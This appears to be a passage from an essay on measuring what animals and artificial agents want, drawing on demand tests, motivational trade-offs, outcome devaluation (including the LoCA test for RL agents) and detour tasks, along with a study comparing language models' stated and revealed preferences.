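Counting the trials in which an agent chooses neither option can show that the test is missing something, but not what. The CoinRun agent, for example, runs to the right whether or not there is a coin in its way. If an experimenter put a coin and a jewel in its levels and swapped their positions from trial to trial, the agent would probably run into each about equally often. The experimenter might record, correctly, that the agent is indifferent between coins and jewels, but miss that it is heading right, because "further right" was not one of the options.

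## How much will the agent pay for what it chooses?

An experimenter can test how hard a mouse will work for a drink by steadily increasing the effort needed to reach it. The mouse might have to press a lever more times, push a heavier door or walk farther. The biologist Marian Dawkins helped to bring this method into the study of animal welfare with *Battery Hens Name Their Price* (1983).

In a consumer demand test, the experimenter plots how much the animal consumes at each price and takes two measures from the curve. The maximum price paid is the highest price at which the animal still buys. Elasticity is the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1 per cent, which is the slope of the curve if both axes are logarithmic. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, liken goods with a flat curve to necessities, which an animal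 will buy at almost any price, and goods with a steep curve to luxuries. They also cite Dawkins's warning that a need can be strong without affecting survival. For example, a caged migratory bird has no reason to migrate but may still have a powerful urge to do so.

### Mink at heavy doors, mice at expensive taps

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used the method to find out what caged mink lack. Their draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes sixteen mink, each living in a farm cage with doors to seven more compartments. One gave access to a pool 20 centimetres deep, and others held an extra nest, toys, a tunnel, a raised platform or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to test how much weight a mink would move for space alone. The researchers loaded the doors with up to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each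 weight on for a week.

The mink spent the most effort on reaching the pool, pushed the heaviest doors to get to it and cut their visits to it least as the door got heavier. The researchers then shut 14 mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34 per cent without the pool and by 50 per cent without food, but did not rise without the extra nest or the empty compartment. The pool therefore also stood out from the nest and the empty compartment on a measure that didn't involve doors.

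In *Using economic techniques*, Mason reports that the different measures of preference generally agreed, but that elasticity depended partly on how much effort a resource took to reach before the door was weighted. The platform illustrates a possible reason. A mink had to climb a two-metre tunnel to reach it, so the same weight on the door increased the total effort by a smaller proportion than it did for resources that were easier to reach.

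*Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* (Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues, 2022) measured how hard mice would work for drinks that mice had ranked in preference tests. Twelve mice entered a test cage one at a time. In one corner, a mouse could open a door to a drink by poking it with its nose, once on the first day, twice on the second and so on. In the next corner, a different drink always took one poke. Making the required pokes in either corner gave the mouse ten seconds of drinking. The test ended for a mouse that failed to make the rising number of pokes two days running. To measure dislike, the researchers put water in the corner where the number rose and an unpleasant liquid in the one-poke corner.

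| Drink with a rising price | Drink for one poke | Highest price paid, in pokes | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine | 64 or more | −0.23 |
| Water | Dilute acid | 22 | −1.35 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | −1.52 |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | −1.62 |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 13 | −1.29 |
| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 8 | −1.09 |
| Water | Weak salt water | 7 | −1.75 |
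| Water | Water | 7 | −0.79 |

In the preference tests, the mice ranked acid second to last and quinine last. The effort they made to avoid each one shows that they disliked quinine far more. No mouse would make more than 22 pokes to avoid acid, but ten of the twelve were still making 64 to avoid quinine when the researchers stopped the test.

Maximum price and elasticity can give different rankings. By maximum price, the mice wanted almond milk much more than a second source of plain water, but the water looks more like a necessity when judged by elasticity. This is because the mice took about seven times as many drinks of almond milk as of water from the same corner at a price of one poke, so their consumption of almond milk had much further to fall as the price rose. On the fitted curves, they still drank more almond milk than water at every price up to their maximum for water. An experimenter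 therefore needs to look at the whole curve as well as its slope.

In the last row of the table, mice made up to seven pokes for water even though the same water took only one poke in the next corner. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading, and it suggests that work is itself rewarding for a caged animal with little else to do. Kahnau and colleagues therefore use seven pokes as a baseline and count only a higher number as evidence that the mice wanted the drink. By that standard, the mice hardly cared about weak sugar and showed no sign of minding weak salt water.

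### Accepting harm to get something

Experiments can also test how much harm an animal will accept to get or keep something, which biologists call a motivational trade-off. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which Elwood and others gave crabs increasingly strong electric shocks inside their shells. On average, crabs left a preferred type of shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred type at 15.0 volts. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched. The flinch therefore looks like a reflex, whereas leaving the shell depended on what the crab would lose. In another experiment, 95 per cent of crabs left their shells in plain water, but only 41 per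 cent did when the water smelled of a predator.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) offered bees two feeders with a 40 per cent sugar solution and two alternatives with 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. They then heated the first pair to 55 °C. Bees whose cool feeders also held 40 per cent sugar reduced their use of the hot feeders from 50 to 30 per cent of feeds. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed from the hot ones. Colours marked the two kinds of feeder, and bees landed without feeding less often as the test went on. This suggests that they were deciding from memory rather than testing the heat each time.

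The results are compatible with these animals weighing sugar, heat, shells and shocks on a common scale of value, but do not require it. Strong sugar might simply dull a bee's response to heat, for example. If there is a common scale, the rates at which an animal trades one thing for another should be consistent. An experimenter could measure how many volts a better shell is worth to a crab and how many volts it takes to outweigh the smell of a predator. With a common scale, those two numbers should predict whether the crab chooses a good shell near the smell or a poor shell away from it. Neither the crab experiments nor the bee experiment included a test like this.

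Trade-offs also don't show that an animal feels anything. Elwood regards his results as consistent with pain but not as proof of it, and so do Gibbons and colleagues. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that a change in appetite is enough to explain some earlier results with bees and sugar. With a few lines of code, a programmer could make an artificial agent that adds points for sugar, subtracts points for heat and picks the feeder with the higher total. It would make good trade-offs, but we wouldn't think it was in pain.

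### What a step costs an artificial agent

In a maze, an experimenter can make an object harder to reach by moving it further away. A robot can be made to use more energy, for instance by climbing a slope. The experimenter can also place something on the route that lost the agent points during training. But there is no natural unit for measuring how much these obstacles deter an artificial agent. Unlike a mouse, which tires from walking, an artificial agent avoids extra steps only to the extent that training has taught it to.

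Suppose that training gave 2 points for reaching a red cross and 1 point for a blue cross, and took away c points for every step before the last. As before, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If an agent reaches an object worth R points on its nth step, its return is

V(n) = γⁿ⁻¹R − c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) = γⁿ⁻¹(R + k) − k, where k = c/(1 − γ).

Now put the blue cross n steps away and the red cross d steps further than that. The indifference point is the value of d at which both options are worth the same. Setting the two returns equal makes n cancel out, which leaves

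d = ln[(2 + k)/(1 + k)] / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.99 and no step penalty, the agent should walk up to 69 extra steps for the red cross. A penalty of 0.01 points per step reduces this maximum to 40 steps, and a penalty of 0.1 to about 9. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the maximum is about 7. The agent that walks 69 extra steps and the one that walks 7 learned from the same two rewards, although an observer would naturally think that the first wants the red cross far more.

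The observer also cannot infer the rewards from the number of extra steps without knowing the training settings. With γ = 0.99, an agent that will walk up to 40 extra steps to the red cross might value it at twice the blue one and have learned a penalty of 0.01 per step, or value it at only 1.5 times the blue one and have learned no penalty. With neither discounting nor a penalty, extra steps don't reduce the agent's return, so it should walk any distance to the cross it values more. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing how far one agent will go for different things, but comparing different agents requires knowing how each was trained.

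The formula assumes that the agent's values match the rewards used in training, which is often the assumption the experimenter wants to test. The experimenter would vary the distance over many trials to find where the agent takes each object half the time. Comparing that distance with the formula's prediction would show whether the agent's values differ from the rewards, provided that the agent learned to discount and to avoid steps as it was trained to.

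### The nearest thing to a demand test

A full demand test would require more and more work for each of several goods until the agent stopped working for it. Perhaps nobody has yet run one on an agent without language. In the closest experiment, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated field with two patches of reward (*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*). A patch gave less reward with every step the agent spent in it, and recovered fully once the agent entered the other one. The agent got no reward while walking between patches, so the distance between them determined how many unrewarded steps it had to take to reach a fresh patch.

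Like foraging animals, the agents stayed longer in a patch when the next one was further away, by about ten steps for each extra metre. On average, they also stayed 16 steps past the point that would have given the highest reward per step. When the researchers allowed for the discount factor used to train each agent, the average gap shrank to about one step, which could be due to chance. Someone who did not know the discount factors might have concluded that the agents were reluctant to leave for some other reason.

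This is good evidence that training settings affect how far an agent will travel for a reward, as the worked example predicts. We can learn little from it about what the agents wanted most, because the experiment offered only one kind of reward. Training had also covered the full range of distances in the test, so the experiment could not show how the agents behave at unfamiliar distances.

### When a price misleads

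An agent facing an unfamiliar obstacle may fail because it can't cope, and this can look like unwillingness. For example, an agent trained in small mazes might get lost in a large one, whatever it wants. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, because breeding for size may have limited what turkeys can physically do. They gave 24 turkeys doors weighted with up to 40 per cent of a bird's body weight. All the birds pushed the heaviest door for feed, so the test didn't find the most weight they would push for it. But this also showed that every bird was strong enough, so weakness alone cannot explain why some did not push the same door for fresh bedding.

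An experimenter can run the same control on an artificial agent by testing each distance with only one object on offer, one that the agent reliably takes. If the agent reaches it, a failure to go as far for something else is more likely to be a refusal. If it doesn't, the result remains ambiguous, since the agent may be able to go that far but unwilling to, even for the reliable object.

An agent that can observe a penalty may still not avoid it, as the agent that followed an "anti-expert" through the wrong spheres showed. So the experimenter also has to confirm first that the agent will avoid the penalty when it doesn't have to give anything up to do so.

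Contrafreeloading could also occur in artificial agents, especially those trained to seek novelty, because a longer route may give them more to see. The control from the mouse experiment works here too. If an agent often walks to the farther of two identical objects, the extra distance is not evidence of how much it wants the object.

Satiation causes a different problem, because a demand curve for a hen applies only to a particular level of hunger. Dawkins found that hens normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire-floored cage with food, but chose the food if they had gone without it beforehand. Many game agents have nothing like hunger. The tenth apple earns them as much as the first, so their demand does not fall as they collect more, and it makes less sense to divide their goals into necessities and luxuries. A robot with a battery may be more like the hen, and a tester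 should measure how much it will give up for something at several levels of charge.

### Subjects that can also say what they want

Unlike a mouse or a maze agent, a language model can state a preference as well as give something up for it, so the two can be compared. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) repeatedly asked three Anthropic models from 2025 what they would like to talk about. They then let each model move between four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room matched the interests the model had stated. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

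Each model did ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, it could move about freely. In the second, after the fourth letter, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2, out of a budget of 200. In the third, after the fourth letter, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table gives the share of letters each model read from its favourite room. Reading evenly across the rooms would give 25 per cent.

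| Model | Free movement | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When movement was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made choices that matched their stated preferences, while 3.7 Sonnet had named favourite topics but read about equally from every room. Once prices were introduced, Opus 4 largely kept to its stated interests, while Sonnet 4 spread its choices almost evenly. When the rooms paid coins, Sonnet 4 still said it preferred philosophical topics but read more letters in the criticism room than in its favourite one. The mismatch was clearest in 3.7 Sonnet, which went in and out of the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

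It is harder to judge how strong these preferences were, because the price was a poor test of them. The coins had no stated use. A single payment gave access to all 20 letters in a room, but Sonnet 4 failed to understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty. In the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it never had to economise. Tagliabue and Dung also point out that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still started in the favourite room in 80 per cent of the sessions with costs, but this doesn't show willingness to pay, because the charges began only after the fourth letter.

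A later study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), made the consequences more real by requiring 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. It found that the models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models call important with the actions they choose in 3,000 written dilemmas, but the models lose nothing whichever action they choose.

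A model's statements are not a fully reliable standard either. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung asked models to rate 42 statements about their own wellbeing, with possible total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but this rose to 204 when the researchers asked it to put its answers in a code block. So if a model's statements conflict with its choices when it has to give something up, the statements may be wrong.

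## Does the agent act for the outcome, or out of habit?

A mouse that pokes a door 18 times for almond milk will clearly work for it, but the number of pokes doesn't show why. The mouse may be poking to get the milk, or poking may have become a habit, a response that the sight of the door triggers regardless of the result. To tell the two apart, psychologists make the reward worthless to the animal in a different setting, then check whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson introduced this test, called outcome devaluation, in 1981.

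*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, in its home cage, it eats pellets until it is full, or the experimenter pairs the pellets with a drug that makes it sick. The rat then goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The last stage has to run without food, because if pressing still brought pellets, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Pressing declines without food anyway, so the experimenter compares it with pressing for a food that the rat still values. If the rat presses less for the spoiled food, it must have combined two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are no longer worth having. Psychologists call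 such pressing goal-directed, and they call it a habit if the rat presses equally for both foods. Rats' pressing is usually goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training.

### Two days of training or seven

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 thirsty mice. The mice pressed a lever for a nutrition drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. At first, every press delivered the drink. Later, a press delivered it only after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds, which weakened the connection between any one press and the drink. One group trained on this second schedule for two days and the other for seven.

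Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had earned by pressing a lever. Before another, it had the other flavour instead. Both meals filled the mouse, but only the first made the lever's flavour less appealing, so fullness alone could not explain a difference between the tests. In each test, the mouse could press the lever for ten minutes but got no drink. Mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the lever's flavour than after filling up on the other. Mice with seven days of training showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63). An earlier check with eight other mice had confirmed that the animals could tell the flavours apart.

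The researchers then repeated the experiment with 39 mice, temporarily silencing part of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, in some of them. Mice with seven days of training and a silenced striatum again pressed less for the spoiled flavour. They must have still known which flavour the lever brought, even though that knowledge didn't control their pressing while the striatum was active. So a failed devaluation test shows what controlled the action at the time, but doesn't show that the animal has lost the knowledge needed to act for the outcome.

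Devaluation tests whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. Contingency degradation tests whether it depends on the action's causing that outcome. The contingency is the difference

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

If a press brings food a tenth of the time and food never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then gives free food just as often when the rat doesn't press. A press still brings food as often as before, but ΔP is now zero, and a rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue.

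Manusky and colleagues made the contingency negative, so that pressing delayed the drink. A drink came every 20 seconds by itself, and any press restarted the clock. Over an hour, the mice with seven days of training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. This kind of test separates goal-directed action from habit less clearly than devaluation does, because the animal experiences the new arrangement and can adjust to it by trial and error.

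### Habits that may not be habits

In people, the effect of extra training has been hard to reproduce. By 2018, only one published experiment had found it. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the effect, two of which repeated the snack experiment. In another of the five, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to either wrist. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

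Two later replications of the snack experiment, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, even after a single day of training, and the researchers concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it right away, so they could have been saving it for later or trying for a high score.

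To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money, and later announced that one of the two would now cost the participants money. Of the 52 students with three days of training, 40 clearly adjusted their responses, compared with only 31 of the 55 with one day, so if anything longer training made people more flexible. The students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued treasure as less unpleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the announcement. The correlation was only 0.32, and it was weaker still in the data from the two snack experiments, so failed devaluation may explain only some of the apparent habits. Even so, an experimenter has to check that the outcome has lost its value for each subject, not just on average, because someone who keeps pressing for gold because they still think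 it is valuable is acting for a goal.

### What a learner stores

AI researchers make a similar distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner stores a value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. One standard method, Sarsa, updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each experience moves the stored value. If the rat learned this way, Q(lever, press) would be high because pressing had been rewarded, but the stored value would not show that the reward was pellets. If pellets then made the rat sick in its home cage, the value would stay the same until the rat pressed again and experienced the result.

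A model-based learner instead stores what each action leads to, p(s′ | s, a), and what reward it brings, r(s, a). It works out values from these when it needs them:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)], with the sum taken over the possible next situations s′.

When the reward for eating pellets falls, recomputing V lowers the value of pressing, even though the learner hasn't pressed the lever since. Many neuroscientists therefore treat goal-directed action as model-based and habit as model-free. The match is not exact, since *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts attribute habits to repetition itself and not to stored values.

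A learner can pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses learners that store a forecast, M(s, s′), of how often they will visit situation s′ after starting from s. The value of s is Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), where r(s′) is the reward in s′. If the reward in one situation falls, the value of every situation that leads there falls too, without any search through possible actions.

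### The same test for artificial agents

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues adapted the idea for artificial agents in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). In their test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), an agent moves through an environment with two rewarded targets. Once it has learned to reach them, the reward at the first target drops. The agent can discover this only in a small zone around that target, and it cannot leave the zone after entering.

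| Stage | Where the agent starts | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anywhere | 4 points | 2 points |
| Devaluation | Inside the zone | 1 point | 2 points, but out of reach |
| Test | Outside the zone | 1 point | 2 points |

Like the home cage in the rat experiment, the zone lets the agent learn that the first target has lost value without giving it a chance to learn by trial and error that it should now go to the second.

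How far an agent should go for the better target depends on its discount factor, as it did with the red and blue crosses. With no step penalty and γ = 0.97, the value in the simplest version of the test, the same formula gives a limit of about 22.8 extra steps for twice the reward. So before the change, the first target is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away than the second. After the change, the same rule applies with the targets swapped. The environment is a grid of 25 squares by 4, so the best direction reverses almost everywhere, even though the reward has changed in only one place.

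In the original version, van Seijen and colleagues then let the agent resume training everywhere and measured how long it took to turn reliably to the second target. Their measure, the LoCA regret, adds up the training steps, weighting each by the share of test runs in which the agent still failed to reach that target. A simple model-based program that recomputed all its values had a regret of zero, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. Sarsa's regret was about 14,900.

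The researchers also tested MuZero, a program that had mastered chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Its task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine could either climb a hill or come to rest in the valley. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free learner. It therefore adapted much better than Sarsa, but not as well as an ideal model-based learner. PlaNet, which also learns a world model, never mastered the original task, so the test could not show how well it adapts.

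Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They paused learning at intervals during the devaluation stage and tested the agent from starting points across the environment. To pass, it had to come close to the best possible return both before and after the change. They tried this on PlaNet, which searches its world model for a good sequence of actions each time it acts, and on DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, which trains a policy on imagined experience. Each had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets, using only camera images. Both learned the original task but failed after the change.

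### Why agents with world models failed

Wan and colleagues first looked for the causes in three small model-based programs. All three did equally well before the change, but only one passed. One of the others updated values only for the squares it was visiting, so the change at the first target never affected its values for squares outside the zone. Wan and colleagues believe a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. The third program predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep behaving as it had in training, so its forecasts still reflected its old policy. Van Seijen and colleagues had suggested that such forecasts might be a reason for MuZero's shortfall. An agent that stored forecasts of its future visits could have the same problem if it had nearly always gone to the first target.

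These two programs mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, whereas Sarsa kept going to the first target, as an animal with a habit would, and collected its single point. The two programs therefore scored lower than Sarsa, although they had a model and it did not. An experimenter who recorded only the score would have missed this difference in behavior.

In PlaNet and DreamerV2, the problem came from the replay buffer, a store of past experience on which the agent keeps training. If the buffer is large, old records of earning 4 points at the first target outweigh the new records of earning 1. If it is small, or if the experimenter empties it at the change, the new records all come from inside the zone, and the network forgets what it had learned about everywhere else. Wan and colleagues saw both problems when they mapped DreamerV2's reward predictions across its environment. The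 agent predicted too much reward at the first target when it kept its old records, and after the buffer was emptied it predicted that reward correctly but made errors elsewhere.

When Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted about 2.5 points at the first target, where the true reward was 1. If it expected no more than 2 at the other target, going to the first was a sensible choice given its predictions. The experimenters had cut the reward, but the agent had not fully learned this, so the target was not fully devalued for it.

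Their remedy was to change what the agent forgets. When a new memory arrives and the buffer already holds enough memories of similar situations, the buffer deletes the oldest of them. Memories of earning 4 points therefore disappear soon after the reward drops, while memories from elsewhere stay. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler program called deep Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible return after devaluation. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 memories, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one. Because the remedy changed only what the agents remembered and trained on, their planning methods must already have been good enough for these tasks, but they had lacked an accurate world model to plan with. The tasks were fairly easy, though. In the arm task, reaching a target took about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer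 tasks may also need better planning.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave agents separate reward predictors for different regions. When a reward didn't fit its past experience, the agent discarded its old memories of that region and retrained only that region's predictor. These agents adapted faster than those with the 2023 buffer, and also coped with noisy rewards and with slippery ground near the first target. However, they divided up their environment by grouping places with similar rewards, which suits a test with two targets and nothing else of value but would be harder to do in a kitchen.

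These results are weak evidence about the version of Dreamer that appeared in *Nature* in 2025, because Alver and colleagues took their Dreamer baselines from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a lifelong learning agent should have, including the ability to revise its knowledge without losing what is still useful. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent had all ten.

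### Agents that have stopped learning

In the LoCA experiments, the agents could learn from the drop in reward before they were tested. Their weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, were frozen only during tests. But as Meinert and colleagues point out, developers commonly deploy a trained network with fixed weights, and the ordinary devaluation test is useless for such an agent.

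The agent's policy is π(action | o, h; θ), where o is what it observes now, h is what it remembers and θ is its weights. Suppose an experimenter makes the coin worthless in one set of levels and then returns a frozen agent to the original ones. The weights haven't changed, and the screen looks the same as before. If the network has no memory, it will choose each action with the same probability as before, whatever its goal is. The experimenter can predict this result without running the test, so it is no evidence of habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where a past event can affect a reply only through the model's weights or the text in its context. Freezing also matters when routes change. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), frozen agents kept heading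 for a closed gate, while agents that could update recovered.

A frozen agent can pass only if its observations or memory reflect the changed value. If a robot can read its battery gauge, for instance, charging the battery would make the charging station less valuable to it, much as a meal makes pellets less valuable to an animal. But if training covered every level of charge, the robot could have learned to go to the station when the gauge is low and do something else when it is high. A better test would use a combination that never occurred in training. The robot could learn a new route to the station while its battery was always low, and the experimenter could then check whether it still took that route with a full battery.

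*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes how a value could change in an agent with memory while its weights stay fixed. The researchers trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on many related tasks. At each step, the network also received its previous action and reward as inputs. Its activity came to carry out a second learning procedure, separate from the one that had adjusted its weights.

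*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that networks of this kind show model-based behaviour in the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell model-based from model-free learning. In this task, the subject first chooses between A, which usually leads to situation X, and B, which usually leads to situation Y. Suppose the subject chooses A but ends up in Y and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because choosing A was followed by a reward, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to lead to Y.

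The network behaved like the second learner, so a frozen agent with a memory could plausibly pass a devaluation test, provided the experimenter doesn't wipe the memory between devaluation and test. However, the network had practised on tasks with the same structure, so the result doesn't show whether it could cope with an unfamiliar kind of change. *Learning to reinforcement learn* places such procedures in a grey area between model-free and model-based learning.

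### What a failure can mean

Suppose an agent is still learning and its predictions show that it has registered the drop from 4 points to 1, but from a distance it still heads for the first target. It may be acting out of habit, with a stored value for each place and no link between those values and the target. Or it may want to reach the target for its own sake, in which case cutting the reward takes away nothing it cares about. The rat experiment avoids this problem because sickness changes how much the rat wants the pellets themselves.

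A conventional chess program has a goal that only its programmers can change. It searches through huge numbers of possible moves for a way to checkmate, and nothing that happens during its games can lower the value it assigns to checkmate. By the laboratory standard it would always fail a devaluation test, yet it would be odd to call its play a habit. A trained network could also have a fixed goal, set in its weights when training ended. Blocking an agent's usual route to the target and seeing whether it finds another would help to distinguish a fixed goal from a habit.

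The agent might also fail because it spent so long in the zone that it forgot the rest of its environment. Experimenters can control for this with artificial agents because, unlike animals, they can be copied. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that did not have the experience being tested. If the experiment involves learning, the copy should start with the same stored memories. In LoCA, the copy could spend just as long in the zone with the reward still at 4 points. If it then got lost on the way back to the first target, the cause would be the confinement rather than the devaluation.

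A pass is easier to interpret, because the agent has to go to the second target as well as avoid the first. Training inside the zone could make a network avoid the first target everywhere, because the same weights control its behaviour in every place, but this alone would not send it to the second. If an agent heads there from all over the environment, without having had the chance to learn to do so by trial and error, it must have used what it already knew about the second target. That is good evidence that the value of the outcomes controls what the agent does, whether it plans or relies on stored forecasts.

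## Does the agent find another way when the usual one is blocked?

A dog will get to a bowl of food by going round a chair, squeezing under a table or pushing a door open, depending on what is in the way. When an agent's movements change with the route but the outcome stays the same, the outcome explains the behaviour better than any one movement does. A dog that had only learned to turn left at the chair would still turn left after someone had closed off that side. Blocking the route can therefore help when outcome devaluation is inconclusive, as it is for a chess program whose goal stays the same whatever happens in its games.

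### Moving away from the food to reach it

In a detour task, a barrier blocks the direct way to a goal, so the subject must first move away from the goal to reach it. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. In one of the earliest, Leonard Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window, but they had to use the door to reach him. Wolfgang Köhler later put food behind a wire fence. Chimpanzees and dogs usually went round the fence, while chickens often tried to go straight through.

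Köhler thought a detour was a good sign that the animal had worked out its route beforehand, but he knew it could also happen by luck. An animal might bump into the fence, give up, wander past the end and then notice the food. So he watched how the animals moved. He expected an animal that had solved the problem to go to the food in one continuous run, and one that succeeded by chance to zigzag in front of the fence until it saw the food from outside.

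An agent can make a smooth detour without planning it. Frogs go round a fence 10 centimetres wide to catch a worm on the other side. If the fence is 20 centimetres wide, they walk straight up to it and push against it repeatedly, though after several trials they learn to go round. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (2016) explains this as the sum of two influences, the worm attracting the frog and the fence repelling it. The attraction extends past the ends of a narrow fence, so the combined influence takes the frog round it.

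Robots can succeed with equally little. Kabadayi and colleagues describe an experiment that gave robots a task designed for chicks. Each robot detected the goal through a barrier, then had to turn its back on it and enter one of four compartments, only two of which led to the goal. Twenty-two of the 24 robots chose a correct one, about as well as the chicks did, although they had no map and stored nothing about where the goal was. The shape of the apparatus guided them to a correct compartment as they explored. One successful detour is therefore weak evidence that an agent is acting for an outcome, though the experiment doesn't show that chicks solve the task the way the robots did. Success with many barriers of different shapes is stronger evidence, because a simple rule that works for one is unlikely to work for all of them.

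### Why an animal that wants the food may fail

In the most widely used detour task today, the animal first learns to take food from a short opaque cylinder by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent cylinder of the same shape, and many animals bump into the front even though they have just learned the way in. In a comparison of 36 species, great apes did best. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes, while parrots did poorly.

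Most researchers think the detour task measures inhibition, the ability to hold back from grabbing at what one can see, so parrots can fail it and still want the food. Many species get round an opaque barrier more easily than a transparent one, and toads, chickens, dogs, macaques and human infants all find detours easier when the goal is further away. So making food more conspicuous can make an animal less likely to get it. If success measured motivation, these results would suggest that animals want food less when they can see it better.

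Other abilities besides inhibition are involved. Chickens do worse with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, while herring gulls do worse with horizontal ones, perhaps because obstacles look different to a bird that flies. An animal that has never met glass may not know that it is solid. Marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did badly with a transparent box until they had practised extensively with an opaque one. Those with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to use the opaque box but had trouble applying what they had learned to the transparent one. Motivation also affects performance, and a low score can't show which of these causes is responsible.

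A successful detour is also ambiguous evidence of a goal, because practice can turn a detour into a habit. More than a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a roundabout path in 75 to 80 trials tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one.

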